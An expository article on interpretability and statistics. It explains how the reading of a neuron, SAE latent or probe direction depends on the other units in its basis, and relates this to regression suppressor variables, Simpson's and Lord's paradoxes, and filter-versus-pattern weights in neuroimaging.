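# How the meaning of an interpretable unit depends on the other units in its basis

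## Units, bases and what a unit is said to mean

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a trained neural network, often by studying one component at a time. They pick out a neuron, or a direction in the space of the network's internal states, look at the inputs that activate it, and give it a name such as "French text" or "Einstein". A unit is any single component named in this way. The name often partly describes the other units that the researcher has put alongside it, even though it reads like a description of that unit alone. Similarly, the weight on one variable in a regression depends on which other variables are in the equation.

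### Activations, directions and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, for the token at each position. This vector is called an activation. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model still used in many experiments, it has 768 entries, so each activation is a point in a 768-dimensional space. "Activation" can also mean how strongly a single unit is on.

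The simplest unit is a neuron, a single entry of such a list. Many neurons are hard to name because they respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore also look at directions, which are vectors that usually involve many neurons. This approach is based on the linear representation hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) define it in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* as the hypothesis that an activation is approximately a sum of directions, one for each concept, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present.

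A basis is a set of directions such that every activation can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The weights are the activation's coordinates. A basis for a 768-dimensional space has 768 directions, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. The neurons already form one such basis.

There are two common ways to look for further directions. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on labelled examples to predict a concept from activations. It takes the dot product of the activation with a vector of weights (multiply matching entries, add up the results) and compares the total with a threshold. This requires a list of concepts to start from. Dictionary learning requires none. A dictionary is a learned set of directions, usually many more than there are dimensions, and the usual tool for learning one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a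 small network that rebuilds each activation from a few directions at a time. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write it as two steps. With $a$ for the activation, these are

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat a = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

The encoder first turns the activation into a list $z$ with one number for each dictionary entry. The function $\sigma$ keeps these numbers at zero or above and sets most of them to zero. The decoder then multiplies each number by a direction and adds the results to give the reconstruction $\hat a$. Training minimises the squared error $\|a-\hat a\|^2$ plus a penalty $\lambda S(z)$, which grows as $z$ becomes less sparse. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and it is active on an input when its number is above zero. The SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2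 small had between 768 and 98,304 latents, so the largest had 128 latents per activation dimension.

Each latent has two vectors. Its row of $W_{enc}$ is a reading vector, whose dot product with the activation gives the latent's value (before the bias and $\sigma$). Its column of $W_{dec}$ is a writing vector, the direction in which the reconstruction moves when that value rises. A probe has only a reading vector, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels, in which the encoder detects and the decoder generates. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) considers gated neurons, a common type whose value is a product of two readings of the input. If each such neuron is split by the sign of its value, each part has a single writing direction and, at least approximately and when it is strongly on, a single reading direction.

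The two vectors answer different questions. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, work with vision networks, where the reading vector shows which patches of an image contain a concept such as sky or fur. It gives no information about whether the network's prediction depends on that concept. To find out, they move the activation along the writing vector and measure the change in the output. (Their vocabulary runs opposite to that of SAEs: they call the writing vector "encoding" and the reading vector "decoding".)

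### Three things that go by the name of meaning

A researcher who says what a unit means may be referring to the inputs on which it is active, the effect of raising it, or the label somebody has given it, and these can differ. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a unit that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Raising it makes the model write about war. The two topics are related, as in "trade war" and "bidding war", but a label based on only one would mislead.

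Most labels are based on the text that activates a unit. *Circuit Insights* (2025) traces the standard procedure to 2023 work that ran text through GPT-2, collected the passages that most activated each neuron, and had GPT-4 describe them. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) uses a variant in which a language model compares a set of texts that activate a latent with a set that don't, and describes the concept present only in the first. It then tests whether the description predicts which texts in a new pair of sets activate the latent.

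Such a test checks a label against the unit's inputs but not its effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels against both, using neurons and SAE latents from four language models. Labels written from activating text were generally better at predicting what activates a unit, while labels written from the tokens a unit promotes were better at predicting what the model writes when the unit's activation is raised, often by wide margins. Combining the two kinds of evidence gave the best results overall. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Position* that a description that predicts when a unit fires on held-out text supports a claim of association but does not confirm the unit's causal role.

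Removing a latent always shifts the reconstruction along the same writing vector, but later layers transform that shift differently in different contexts, so a unit may not have a single effect on the output. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed one latent at a time from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded the changes in the model's scores for every possible next token. Among latents that help the model link cities to countries, removal pushed the scores in a consistent direction for only 5 of 7,715, 14 of 1,167 and 6 of 1,750 latents in three SAE designs. The thresholds are strict and the experiments cover one layer of one small model, so the rarity matters more than the exact counts. A consistent direction is a lot to expect of a latent that takes part in copying, for example, because copying "apple" and copying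 "car" have to raise the scores of different words. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) reports a similar result for groups of units in vision and language models, where the same frozen group can promote a factor for one readout and oppose it for another.

This makes it hard to decide when two latents are the same. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) use "feature" only for the property of the network that a latent may capture. They prove that the similarity of two latents' writing vectors does not constrain how similarly the latents fire, or vice versa. Two latents can share a writing vector and never fire on the same input, for instance when they divide the occurrences of one concept between them. It is also possible for latents with perpendicular writing vectors to fire in perfect proportion to each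 other. In both cases the SAE may reconstruct every activation exactly.

### A coordinate belongs to the whole basis

Two dimensions are enough to show how a unit depends on its neighbours. Take the activation (3, 2) and the basis (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first coordinate is 3 and the second is 2. Now keep the first direction and replace the second by (1, 1). Since

$$(3,2) = 1\cdot(1,0) + 2\cdot(1,1),$$

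the first coordinate has dropped from 3 to 1. The activation is the same and so is the first direction. The second direction now covers part of what the first used to cover, and less remains for the first.

The change is more than a rescaling, as a few other activations make clear.

| Activation | First coordinate, with (0, 1) as the other direction | First coordinate, with (1, 1) as the other direction |
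|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |

The unit's strongest example is (3, 2) in the first basis and (2, 0) in the second. Anyone who labels the unit from its strongest examples will therefore look at different texts in each basis and may well choose a different label.

A little matrix algebra gives the general rule. Put the writing vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $D$, and put the coordinates in a list $c$. Then $a = Dc$, and so $c = D^{-1}a$. Each coordinate is the dot product of the activation with one row of $D^{-1}$, which makes the rows of the inverse the reading vectors. For the two bases above,

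$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Changing the second unit's writing vector changed the first unit's reading vector from (1, 0) to (1, −1), even though the first unit's writing vector stayed the same. The second unit's own reading vector is still (0, 1), so only the first unit's readings changed.

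This looks odd until one asks what a reading vector has to do. Because $D^{-1}D$ is the identity matrix, the reading vector of a unit must have dot product 1 with the unit's own writing vector and dot product 0 with every other writing vector. In a space of $n$ dimensions the $n-1$ zeros already pin the reading vector to a single line. The unit's own writing vector settles only its length and sign. Doumanoglou and colleagues use the same two conditions for a concept mixed with a "distractor", a direction that carries unrelated variation: the right filter has dot product 1 with the concept's direction and is perpendicular to the distractor. A filter of this kind puts weight on whatever cancels the distractor, whether or not it has anything to do with the concept. (Regression has its own version in suppressor variables, predictors unrelated to the outcome that earn a weight by cancelling noise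 in another predictor.)

Changing the other units can also change a unit's writing vector while its reading vector stays the same. A forum post, *The second fundamental confusion of calculus*, relays an example from Roger Penrose's book *The Road to Reality*, in which the coordinates of a plane change from $x$ and $y$ to $X = x$ and $Y = y + x$. The derivative of a function $f$ with respect to the first coordinate changes from $f_x$ to $f_X = f_x - f_y$, even though that coordinate is the same as before. The derivative with respect to the redefined second coordinate is unchanged, $f_Y = f_y$. Calculus Subwiki's *Meaning of partial derivative depends on entire coordinate system* explains that a partial derivative measures the effect of one variable with the others held constant, so it depends on what the others are. Here, holding $Y$ constant while $x$ rises by one means lowering $y$ by one.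 If the first coordinate is treated as a unit, its reading vector stays at (1, 0) and its writing vector changes from (1, 0) to (1, −1). "The effect of raising this unit" is therefore incomplete until one knows what stays fixed.

The choice of basis matters in real networks too. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) uses a unit's weights to predict which eight tokens drive it most strongly, then checks the prediction by substituting tokens and measuring the unit's response. The prediction recovers 58.9 percent of the true set when the weights are expressed in a basis suited to the unit's own layer, and 7 percent when they are expressed in terms of the model's output vocabulary, a common shortcut. Chance would recover 1.6 percent.

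### When the other directions make no difference

If every other writing vector is perpendicular to a unit's own, the unit's writing vector already has the required zero dot product with the others, so its reading vector is the same vector divided by its squared length. The other writing vectors can then change without changing the unit's coordinate, provided they stay perpendicular to this one. More generally, if a unit's own writing vector is fixed, its coordinate stays the same on every activation exactly when the other writing vectors span the same subspace as before. In the example, (0, 1) and (1, 1) span different lines, so the coordinate changed.

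An orthogonal basis, in which all the directions are perpendicular, protects each unit in this way but does not settle which orthogonal basis to use. Shi and colleagues describe two concepts, each represented by its own neuron. If the two concept directions are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both concepts, although the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. Unless the network's operations single out one set of axes (a privileged basis), there is no geometric reason to prefer either description.

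### More directions than dimensions

A space has room for only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. A dictionary usually has many more entries than that, so some of them must overlap, and a further problem appears: descriptions are no longer unique. Put all three directions from the example into one dictionary, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Then (3, 2) has the coefficients

$$(3-t,\; 2-t,\; t)$$

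for any number $t$ at all. With $t=0$ the first coefficient is 3, with $t=2$ it is 1 and with $t=3$ it is 0. No matrix inverse exists to choose between them, so a further rule must.

The usual rule is sparsity, which has several versions. Minimising the number of active directions leaves a three-way tie here, since each of those values of $t$ uses two. Forbidding negative coefficients rules out $t=3$, which would make the second coefficient −1. Minimising the sum of the coefficients' absolute values then gives $t=2$, and the first unit has the value 1. A different rule may give the unit a different value, even when the activation and the dictionary stay the same.

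An SAE does not search through the possible descriptions of each activation. Its encoder computes all the latents in one pass, from reading vectors that it learned in training. Suppose that the activation really is a sum of concept directions $w_j$ with strengths $f_j$. Shi and colleagues split the reading of unit $i$, with reading vector $v_i$, into signal and cross-talk:

$$v_i\cdot a = (v_i\cdot w_i)\,f_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(v_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j.$$

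In a basis, the reading vectors can make every cross-talk term zero. With more directions than dimensions, they cannot do so for all units at once, and the nonlinear function $\sigma$ has to remove as much of the remaining cross-talk as it can. For example, suppose three concepts have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and each direction is its own reading vector. If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and setting negative values to zero removes the cross-talk completely. But if all three concepts are present in equal strength, their directions add up to zero, so the activation is the same as if none were present, and no decoder could tell the two cases apart.

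Reading a latent thus relies on an assumption about which concepts occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that when two concepts always appear together in the data, no method that only rebuilds activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Even independent concepts can allow more than one dictionary. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two latents active at a time. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, can do so with one active at a time. A blue square activates "blue" and "square" in the first dictionary and "blue square" in the second. The sparsity penalty favours the second if the dictionary is large enough. Joshi and colleagues hold that training an SAE yields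 a sparse basis for the activations, in a loose sense of "basis", but does not by itself establish that the basis is the only one.

In the plane, it was easy to see the other directions and the effect of replacing one. In a trained network, the other units depend on the variables in a probe, the coordinates of a layer, the size of a dictionary or the random start of a training run, and a researcher who names one unit rarely inspects the rest. Whether a statement about a unit stays true when the others change may depend on whether it describes the inputs that activate the unit, the effect of raising its value or its label.

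## Suppressor variables and Simpson's paradox in regression

Linear regression predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of other measurements, called predictors. Each predictor's weight depends on which other predictors are included, just as a vector's coordinate along one basis vector depends on the rest of the basis. With two predictors, a short formula describes this dependence, including cases where adding one predictor shrinks the other's weight, inflates it or flips its sign.

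### The weight of one predictor beside another

Call the outcome $y$ and the predictors $x_1$ and $x_2$. Standardize all three, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1, and write $r_{1y}$, $r_{2y}$ and $r_{12}$ for their correlations. If $x_1$ is the only predictor, its weight is simply $r_{1y}$. This is a marginal association: it describes how $x_1$ and $y$ vary together when nothing else is held fixed. With both predictors in the equation, the weights that give the smallest average squared error are

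$$b_1 = \frac{r_{1y} - r_{12}\,r_{2y}}{1 - r_{12}^2}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{r_{2y} - r_{12}\,r_{1y}}{1 - r_{12}^2}.$$

The best linear prediction of $x_1$ from $x_2$ is $r_{12}x_2$, which leaves the residual $x_1 - r_{12}x_2$, the part of $x_1$ that $x_2$ cannot account for. The numerator of $b_1$ is the covariance of this residual with $y$. It equals the overall correlation $r_{1y}$ minus $r_{12}r_{2y}$, the correlation that $x_1$ would have with $y$ if it were related to $y$ only through its correlation with $x_2$. The denominator is the variance of the residual. So $b_1$ is the slope of $y$ on the residual, a conditional association that describes how $y$ varies with $x_1$ among cases that have the same $x_2$. The residual has zero correlation with $x_2$, just as a unit's reading vector has zero dot product with the writing vectors of the other units.

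If the predictors are uncorrelated ($r_{12} = 0$), $b_1$ equals $r_{1y}$. Otherwise $b_1$ also depends on $r_{2y}$, the other predictor's correlation with the outcome. In *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither*, Nickerson and Brown (2019) give a set of examples that hold $r_{1y}$ at 0.44 and $r_{12}$ at 0.60 and vary $r_{2y}$.

| Correlation of $x_2$ with the outcome | Weight of $x_1$ | Weight of $x_2$ | Name of the pattern |
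|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.10 | Redundancy |
| 0.10 | 0.59 | −0.26 | Negative suppression |
| 0.00 | 0.69 | −0.41 | Classical suppression |
| −0.20 | 0.88 | −0.73 | Reciprocal suppression |

The weight of $x_1$ more than doubles from the top row to the bottom, although its correlations with the outcome and with $x_2$ are the same in every row. Redundancy is the most common pattern and the one people tend to expect. The two predictors carry some of the same information about the outcome, so each gets a smaller weight than it would alone. In the other three rows, $x_1$ gets a larger weight than it would alone.

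### How a useless predictor earns a weight

Classical suppression is the strangest of these at first sight, because a predictor with no relation to the outcome improves the prediction. Suppose that $r_{1y} = 0.5$, $r_{2y} = 0$ and $r_{12} = 0.6$. On its own, $x_1$ explains $0.5^2 = 0.25$ of the variance of $y$, and $x_2$ explains none. Together they get the weights

$$b_1 = \frac{0.5 - 0}{1 - 0.36} = 0.78, \qquad b_2 = \frac{0 - 0.6\cdot 0.5}{1 - 0.36} = -0.47,$$

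and the explained share of the variance, $R^2 = r_{1y}b_1 + r_{2y}b_2$, rises to 0.39.

The extra 0.14 comes from $x_1$, which can be split into the part it shares with $x_2$ and a remainder, $x_1 = 0.6\,x_2 + 0.8\,e$, where $e$ is standardized and uncorrelated with $x_2$. Since $x_2$ is uncorrelated with $y$, the correlation between $x_1$ and $y$ comes entirely from $e$. The correlation of $e$ with $y$ is therefore $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$, whose square is 0.39. The regression's prediction is a multiple of $e$, because $0.78\,x_1 - 0.47\,x_2$ equals $0.78\,(x_1 - 0.6\,x_2)$. The predictor $x_2$ gets a nonzero weight because subtracting $0.6\,x_2$ removes the part of $x_1$ that is uncorrelated with $y$.

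Cases with high $x_2$ have average $y$, even though the weight of $x_2$ is −0.47. The formulas imply that $r_{2y} = b_2 + r_{12}b_1$, so the marginal association of $x_2$ with $y$ is its own weight plus a contribution from $x_1$, which is correlated with $x_2$. Here the two parts are −0.47 and +0.47, so they cancel. A linear probe may likewise give a large weight to a direction that carries no information about the concept.

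Pandey and Elliott (2010), in *Suppressor Variables in Social Work Research*, trace the idea of suppression back to 1939, when Horst Mendershausen described "clearing variates", which have no connection with the outcome but help to predict it through their connection with other predictors. Paul Horst named it in 1941. He divided predictors into prediction variables, which correlate appreciably with the outcome, and suppression variables, which hardly correlate with it but do correlate with the prediction variables. He generally expected prediction variables to have positive weights and suppression variables to have negative ones. In his best-known example, a test of technical ability predicts how well pilots navigate, but the scores also partly reflect verbal ability, which has almost no correlation with navigation. Adding a verbal test with a negative weight removes some of that irrelevant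 variation.

Ardie Lubin widened the idea in 1957 to include predictors that correlate positively with the outcome but get a negative weight. In 1974, Anthony Conger redefined a suppressor as a variable that increases another predictor's weight when added to the equation, whatever its own weight or correlation with the outcome. One variable can therefore be a negative suppressor for one predictor and a reciprocal suppressor for another. Conger's definition made "suppressor" a term for how variables relate within one equation, whereas Horst had used it for a type of variable that one could identify from a table of correlations.

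Researchers often screen out predictors that have no correlation with the outcome before they fit a regression, which can remove suppressors. Pandey and Elliott cite a 2003 study by Walker of administrators' salaries at educational institutions. At private institutions, level of education had a correlation of only 0.014 with salary, but adding it to the other predictors raised $R^2$ from 0.22 to 0.36, and its weight was negative. At public institutions, the same addition raised $R^2$ only from 0.26 to 0.28. A gain that small is weak evidence of suppression, since adding a predictor never lowers $R^2$ on the data used for fitting and usually raises it a little by chance.

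### When the sign flips

A predictor's weight can also have the opposite sign to its correlation with the outcome. Take $r_{1y} = 0.3$, $r_{2y} = 0.6$ and $r_{12} = 0.7$. Then

$$b_1 = \frac{0.3 - 0.7\cdot 0.6}{1 - 0.49} = \frac{-0.12}{0.51} = -0.24.$$

If $x_1$ were related to $y$ only through its correlation with $x_2$, its correlation with $y$ would be 0.42. The actual correlation is only 0.3, so among cases with the same $x_2$, a higher $x_1$ goes with a lower $y$. When all three correlations are positive and $r_{1y}$ is smaller than $r_{2y}$, $b_1$ is negative whenever $r_{12}$ is greater than $r_{1y}/r_{2y}$, which is 0.5 in this example.

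Even people who teach statistics can easily get the conditions for suppression wrong. Statistical Horizons' *When do suppressor effects occur* acknowledges its writer's initial mistake of claiming that suppression requires correlations with inconsistent signs. In a counterexample, two predictors have correlations of 0.40 and 0.20 with the outcome and 0.60 with each other. All three correlations are positive, but the regression weights are 0.44 and −0.06.

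With more than two predictors, the sign of the weight on $x_1$ can depend on which of the other candidate variables are in the equation. Knaeble and Dutter (2015), in *Reversals of Least-Squares Estimates and Model-Independent Estimation for Directions of Unique Effects*, prove a condition that rules out a flip. It uses two correlations, one between $x_1$ and its best linear prediction from all the candidates, and the other between $y$ and its best linear prediction from the same candidates. If the product of these correlations is less than the size of $r_{1y}$, no selection of the candidates can flip the sign. For example, if the candidates jointly explain a quarter of the variance of $x_1$ and a quarter of the variance of $y$, the product is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, so when $r_{1y}$ is 0.3 the weight stays positive. The size of the weight can still change. The condition also gets harder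 to meet as candidates are added, because an extra candidate can raise the two correlations but never lower them.

### Simpson's paradox

The same reversal can occur in a table of counts, where it is called Simpson's paradox. The standard example comes from a study of kidney stone treatments. *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986) compared open surgery with, among others, percutaneous nephrolithotomy, which removes stones through a small puncture in the skin. A treatment counted as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. Open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients and the puncture method in 289 of 350, so the puncture method looks better. Nickerson and Brown grouped the same patients by stone size.

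| | Open surgery | Puncture method |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better for both small and large stones. It did worse overall because three quarters of the open operations were for large stones, which are harder to treat successfully, while more than three quarters of the puncture operations were for small ones. Each treatment's overall rate is an average of the two rates above it, weighted by its mix of small and large stones. If both treatments had been used on the same mix of stone sizes as in the whole group of 700 patients, the same success rates within each size would have given overall rates of 83 percent for open surgery and 78 percent for the puncture method.

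A regression gives the same result. If the puncture method, small stones and success are coded as 1 and their alternatives as 0, the correlations are about 0.06 between treatment and success, 0.20 between stone size and success, and 0.52 between treatment and stone size. Because 0.52 is greater than 0.06/0.20, adding stone size to the equation reverses the sign of the treatment's weight, from 0.06 to about −0.07. (Nickerson and Brown print −0.23, but their formula gives −0.07.) This means the puncture method's success rate is about five percentage points higher overall but about five points lower among patients with stones of the same size.

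Edward Simpson's own example, from 1951, is milder. In his invented data, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients die, so treatment and death have no overall association. But within each sex, treated patients die less often than untreated ones (38 against 43 percent for men, 56 against 60 percent for women). As in classical suppression, an association appears only when another variable, here sex, is taken into account. Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had described the phenomenon around 1900.

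A full reversal is uncommon but not extremely rare. In *Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle*, Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan (2024) randomly generated the probabilities for tables of three yes-or-no variables and found a reversal in about 4.3 percent of them. Earlier work that drew the random numbers in other ways found reversals in 1.7 and 2.7 percent. These figures don't measure how often reversals occur in real data, where variables are not drawn at random and analysts choose what to tabulate.

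### The dispute over Lord's paradox

Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, argue that in all three, controlling for another variable reverses, weakens or strengthens an association. On their account, the name depends only on whether the variables are categorical or continuous.

They illustrate this with simulated data on 1,000 men, in which birth weight, adult weight and blood pressure all correlate positively. Suppression appears when all three are continuous measurements. An extra kilogram at birth goes with blood pressure that is 1.86 mmHg higher overall, but 3.71 mmHg lower among men of the same adult weight. Simpson's paradox appears when they divide each measurement into high and low. High blood pressure is more common among men with a high birth weight than among those with a low one (36.2 against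 27.2 percent), but less common within each band of adult weight (19.9 against 23.1 percent in the low band, and 55.0 against 56.9 percent in the high band). What they call Lord's paradox appears when they divide only birth weight into two groups. The group with higher birth weight has blood pressure that is 2.49 mmHg higher before adjusting for adult weight and 2.94 mmHg lower afterwards.

Nickerson and Brown agree about Simpson's paradox, but they match a full reversal to negative suppression and Simpson's milder version to classical suppression. Their word "equivalent" is a little too strong. The regression weight is an average of the associations within the groups, so it is negative if they are all negative. But it can also be negative when one group has a strong negative association and another has a weak positive one, which is not Simpson's paradox.

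They object mainly to including Lord's paradox. In 1967 Frederic Lord imagined a university that weighs its students in September and again in June to find out whether dining hall food affects men and women differently. One analysis compares the average change in weight and finds no difference between the sexes. Another predicts June weight from sex and September weight, and finds that men end up heavier than women who started at the same weight. Both analyses use the September weight. Subtracting it from the June weight is the same as including it in the regression with its coefficient fixed at 1, while the second analysis uses the coefficient that best fits the data.

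Nickerson and Brown illustrate this with a small invented dataset. One group averages 30 on a test both before and after some interval, and the other averages 70 both times. Within each group, scoring ten points higher on the earlier test goes with scoring five points higher on the later one. The groups differ by 40 points on each test, and the estimated effect of group depends on how much of the earlier difference the analysis subtracts.

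| Treatment of the earlier test | Effect of group on the later test |
|---|---|
| Left out | 40 |
| Included, with the best-fitting weight of 0.5 | 40 − 0.5 × 40 = 20 |
| Included, with its weight fixed at 1 | 40 − 40 = 0 |

Lord's puzzle is the gap between 20 and 0. Suppression and Simpson's paradox concern how a result changes when a variable is included. Here the result drops from 40 to 20, which is ordinary redundancy, so the data contain Lord's paradox without any suppression. (Nickerson and Brown's text swaps the results of the two analyses, but this does not affect the argument.) By the same standard, the blood-pressure example that Tu and colleagues call Lord's paradox is negative suppression, because it compares equations with and without adult weight. Lord's comparison would require subtracting a man's weight from his blood pressure, which makes no sense.

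In *Response to*, Gilthorpe and Tu (2020), two of the original authors, concede that the algebra of Lord's 1967 example is different. They point to Lord's 1969 note, which considers cases where the earlier and later measurements are on different scales, so one can't be subtracted from the other. As in suppression, the choice is then whether to adjust for the earlier measurement. They also hold that the question in all three puzzles is whether the adjustment is valid and meaningful. Nickerson and Brown seem right about the 1967 puzzle, and whether its name should also cover the 1969 cases is mostly a matter of terminology. Both sides agree that the data alone cannot settle which analysis to use.

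### Choosing what to hold fixed

In *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox*, a reply to Tu and colleagues, Arah (2008) mainly argues that whether to hold adult weight fixed depends on what causes what. The correlations among birth weight, adult weight and blood pressure fit several causal explanations that call for different analyses.

Birth weight might affect blood pressure partly through adult weight. Holding adult weight fixed then removes part of the effect, so anyone who wants the total effect should leave adult weight out. Alternatively, some unmeasured factor, perhaps genetic, might affect both birth weight and adult weight, and adult weight might affect blood pressure. Birth weight and blood pressure would then be associated even if birth weight had no effect, and holding adult weight fixed removes this spurious association. A third possibility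 is that one hidden factor affects birth weight and adult weight, while a separate hidden factor affects adult weight and blood pressure. Leaving adult weight out is then correct, because holding it fixed would create an association between the two otherwise unrelated factors. Among men of the same adult weight, those with more of one factor tend to have less of the other.

The order of events does not always determine whether to adjust for a third variable. Gilthorpe and Tu recommend adjusting for it if it comes before the supposed cause. If it comes after, they say it lies on the path from cause to outcome and should be left out, unless the aim is to estimate only the direct effect. For Lord's students, this means leaving September weight out when asking about the effect of sex, and including it when asking about the effect of a hall of residence assigned after the September weighing. The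 rule gives sensible answers in both cases, but it fails in Arah's story of the genetic factor, where adult weight comes after birth weight and the analysis still has to adjust for it.

Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan discuss two examples from Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick in which the same pattern of reversal calls for opposite choices. In the first, a treatment looks harmful overall but helpful among men and among women. The usual advice is to trust the results within each sex, since sex may influence both who gets the treatment and who recovers. The second compares the yields of two plant varieties, with plant height as the third variable. If the variety affects yield partly by making plants taller, comparing only plants of the same height leaves out that part of the effect, so the overall comparison is better for the grower.

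Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan doubt that the causal stories behind this advice are always right, since a plant's genes, for instance, might influence both its height and the colour that identifies its variety. They prove that if an unobserved common cause with two values accounts for the whole association between the third variable and the other two, the within-group comparison gives the correct direction. With three or more values, either comparison may be right. This result helps when such a cause is plausible, but it replaces one causal assumption with another.

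The two numbers for birth weight in the simulated data do not contradict each other. A man who was a kilogram heavier at birth weighs on average 11.98 kg more as an adult, and each of those kilograms goes with 0.465 mmHg of blood pressure among men of the same birth weight. So

$$-3.71 + 0.465 \times 11.98 = 1.86,$$

which is the overall slope. It is natural to call −3.71 the direct effect of birth weight and the rest its indirect effect. Tu and colleagues are wary of this, because one could equally hold fixed a man's height, or his weight at the age of one or two, and each choice would give a different "direct" effect. The overall slope would stay at 1.86.

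The choice also depends on what the equation is for. Arah distinguishes whether birth weight causes high blood pressure from whether it helps to predict high blood pressure. A suppressor is worth including for prediction whenever it reduces the error on new cases, but it can make a causal estimate less accurate. Kim (2019), in *The Causal Structure of Suppressor Variables*, shows that classical suppressors have the same causal structure as instrumental variables, which are related to a supposed cause and are related to the outcome, if at all, only through that cause. Kim advises including them for prediction and excluding them for causal explanation. In the earlier example, adding $x_2$ raised the weight of $x_1$ from 0.5 to 0.78 because the formula divides by 0.64, and it would have done so whatever produced the correlation of 0.5. If a hidden common cause produced it and $x_1$ has no effect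 on $y$, the true effect is zero, so 0.78 is a worse estimate than 0.5.

A regression weight is therefore the difference in predicted outcome between cases that differ by one unit in this predictor and are alike in all the others in the equation. In the kidney-stone data, the treatment has one weight when patients in general are compared and another when patients with stones of the same size are compared, and each is correct for its comparison. If the patients' ages were added to the equation, the comparison would be between patients of the same age with stones of the same size, and the weight of the treatment could change again.

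## Probe weights and the direction along which a concept varies

A linear probe works much like a regression whose predictors are the hundreds or thousands of entries in an activation, so each weight describes how one entry is associated with the concept, conditional on the other entries. The weight vector usually differs from the direction in which activations move when the concept is present, and in language models the two can be close to perpendicular.

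Brain researchers ran into this problem earlier, when they trained classifiers on many measurement channels at once and wanted to know which parts of the brain carry the signal.

### Two channels and one signal

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the problem with two channels. The first records a signal of interest $s$ mixed with a distractor $d$, such as a heartbeat. The second records only the distractor:

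$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

Since $x_1 - x_2 = s$, the weights (1, −1) recover the signal exactly. The two weights are equal in magnitude, but the second channel contains none of the signal. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

The second channel is a classical suppressor. The geometry is the same as in the first section's two-dimensional basis. The writing vectors are (1, 0) for $s$ and (1, 1) for $d$, so the reading vector for $s$ is (1, −1). If the second channel picked up the distractor at double strength, the weights would be (1, −½), even though the signal had not changed.

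Haufe and colleagues call the reading vector a filter and the writing vector a pattern. In another of their examples, the two classes have averages of 1.5 and −1.5 in the first channel and both average 0 in the second, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), so the channel with no information about the class gets twice the weight of the other. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, the second has 0.04, and the weighted sum has 0.92.

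### From the weights to the pattern

The covariance matrix of the data, $\Sigma_x$, makes it possible to compute a pattern from a filter. For a single filter $w$, the pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(w^\top x)}.$$

The numerator lists the covariance of each channel with the filter's output. Each entry of the pattern is thus a regression slope, the average rise in one channel when the output rises by one. If $s$ and $d$ are uncorrelated and have variances $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_d^2$, the two-channel example gives

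$$\begin{pmatrix}\sigma_s^2+\sigma_d^2 & \sigma_d^2\\ \sigma_d^2 & \sigma_d^2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\sigma_s^2\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Dividing by the output's variance, $\sigma_s^2$, leaves (1, 0), which is the signal's writing vector.

For several filters that form the columns of a matrix $W$, the rule becomes $A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}$, where $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ is the covariance matrix of their outputs. Haufe and colleagues prove that these are the only patterns that leave a remainder uncorrelated with the outputs. If there are as many independent filters as channels, $A$ is the transposed inverse of $W$, as in a basis. With fewer filters, the patterns depend on the data as well as the weights, so the same probe can have different patterns on two datasets.

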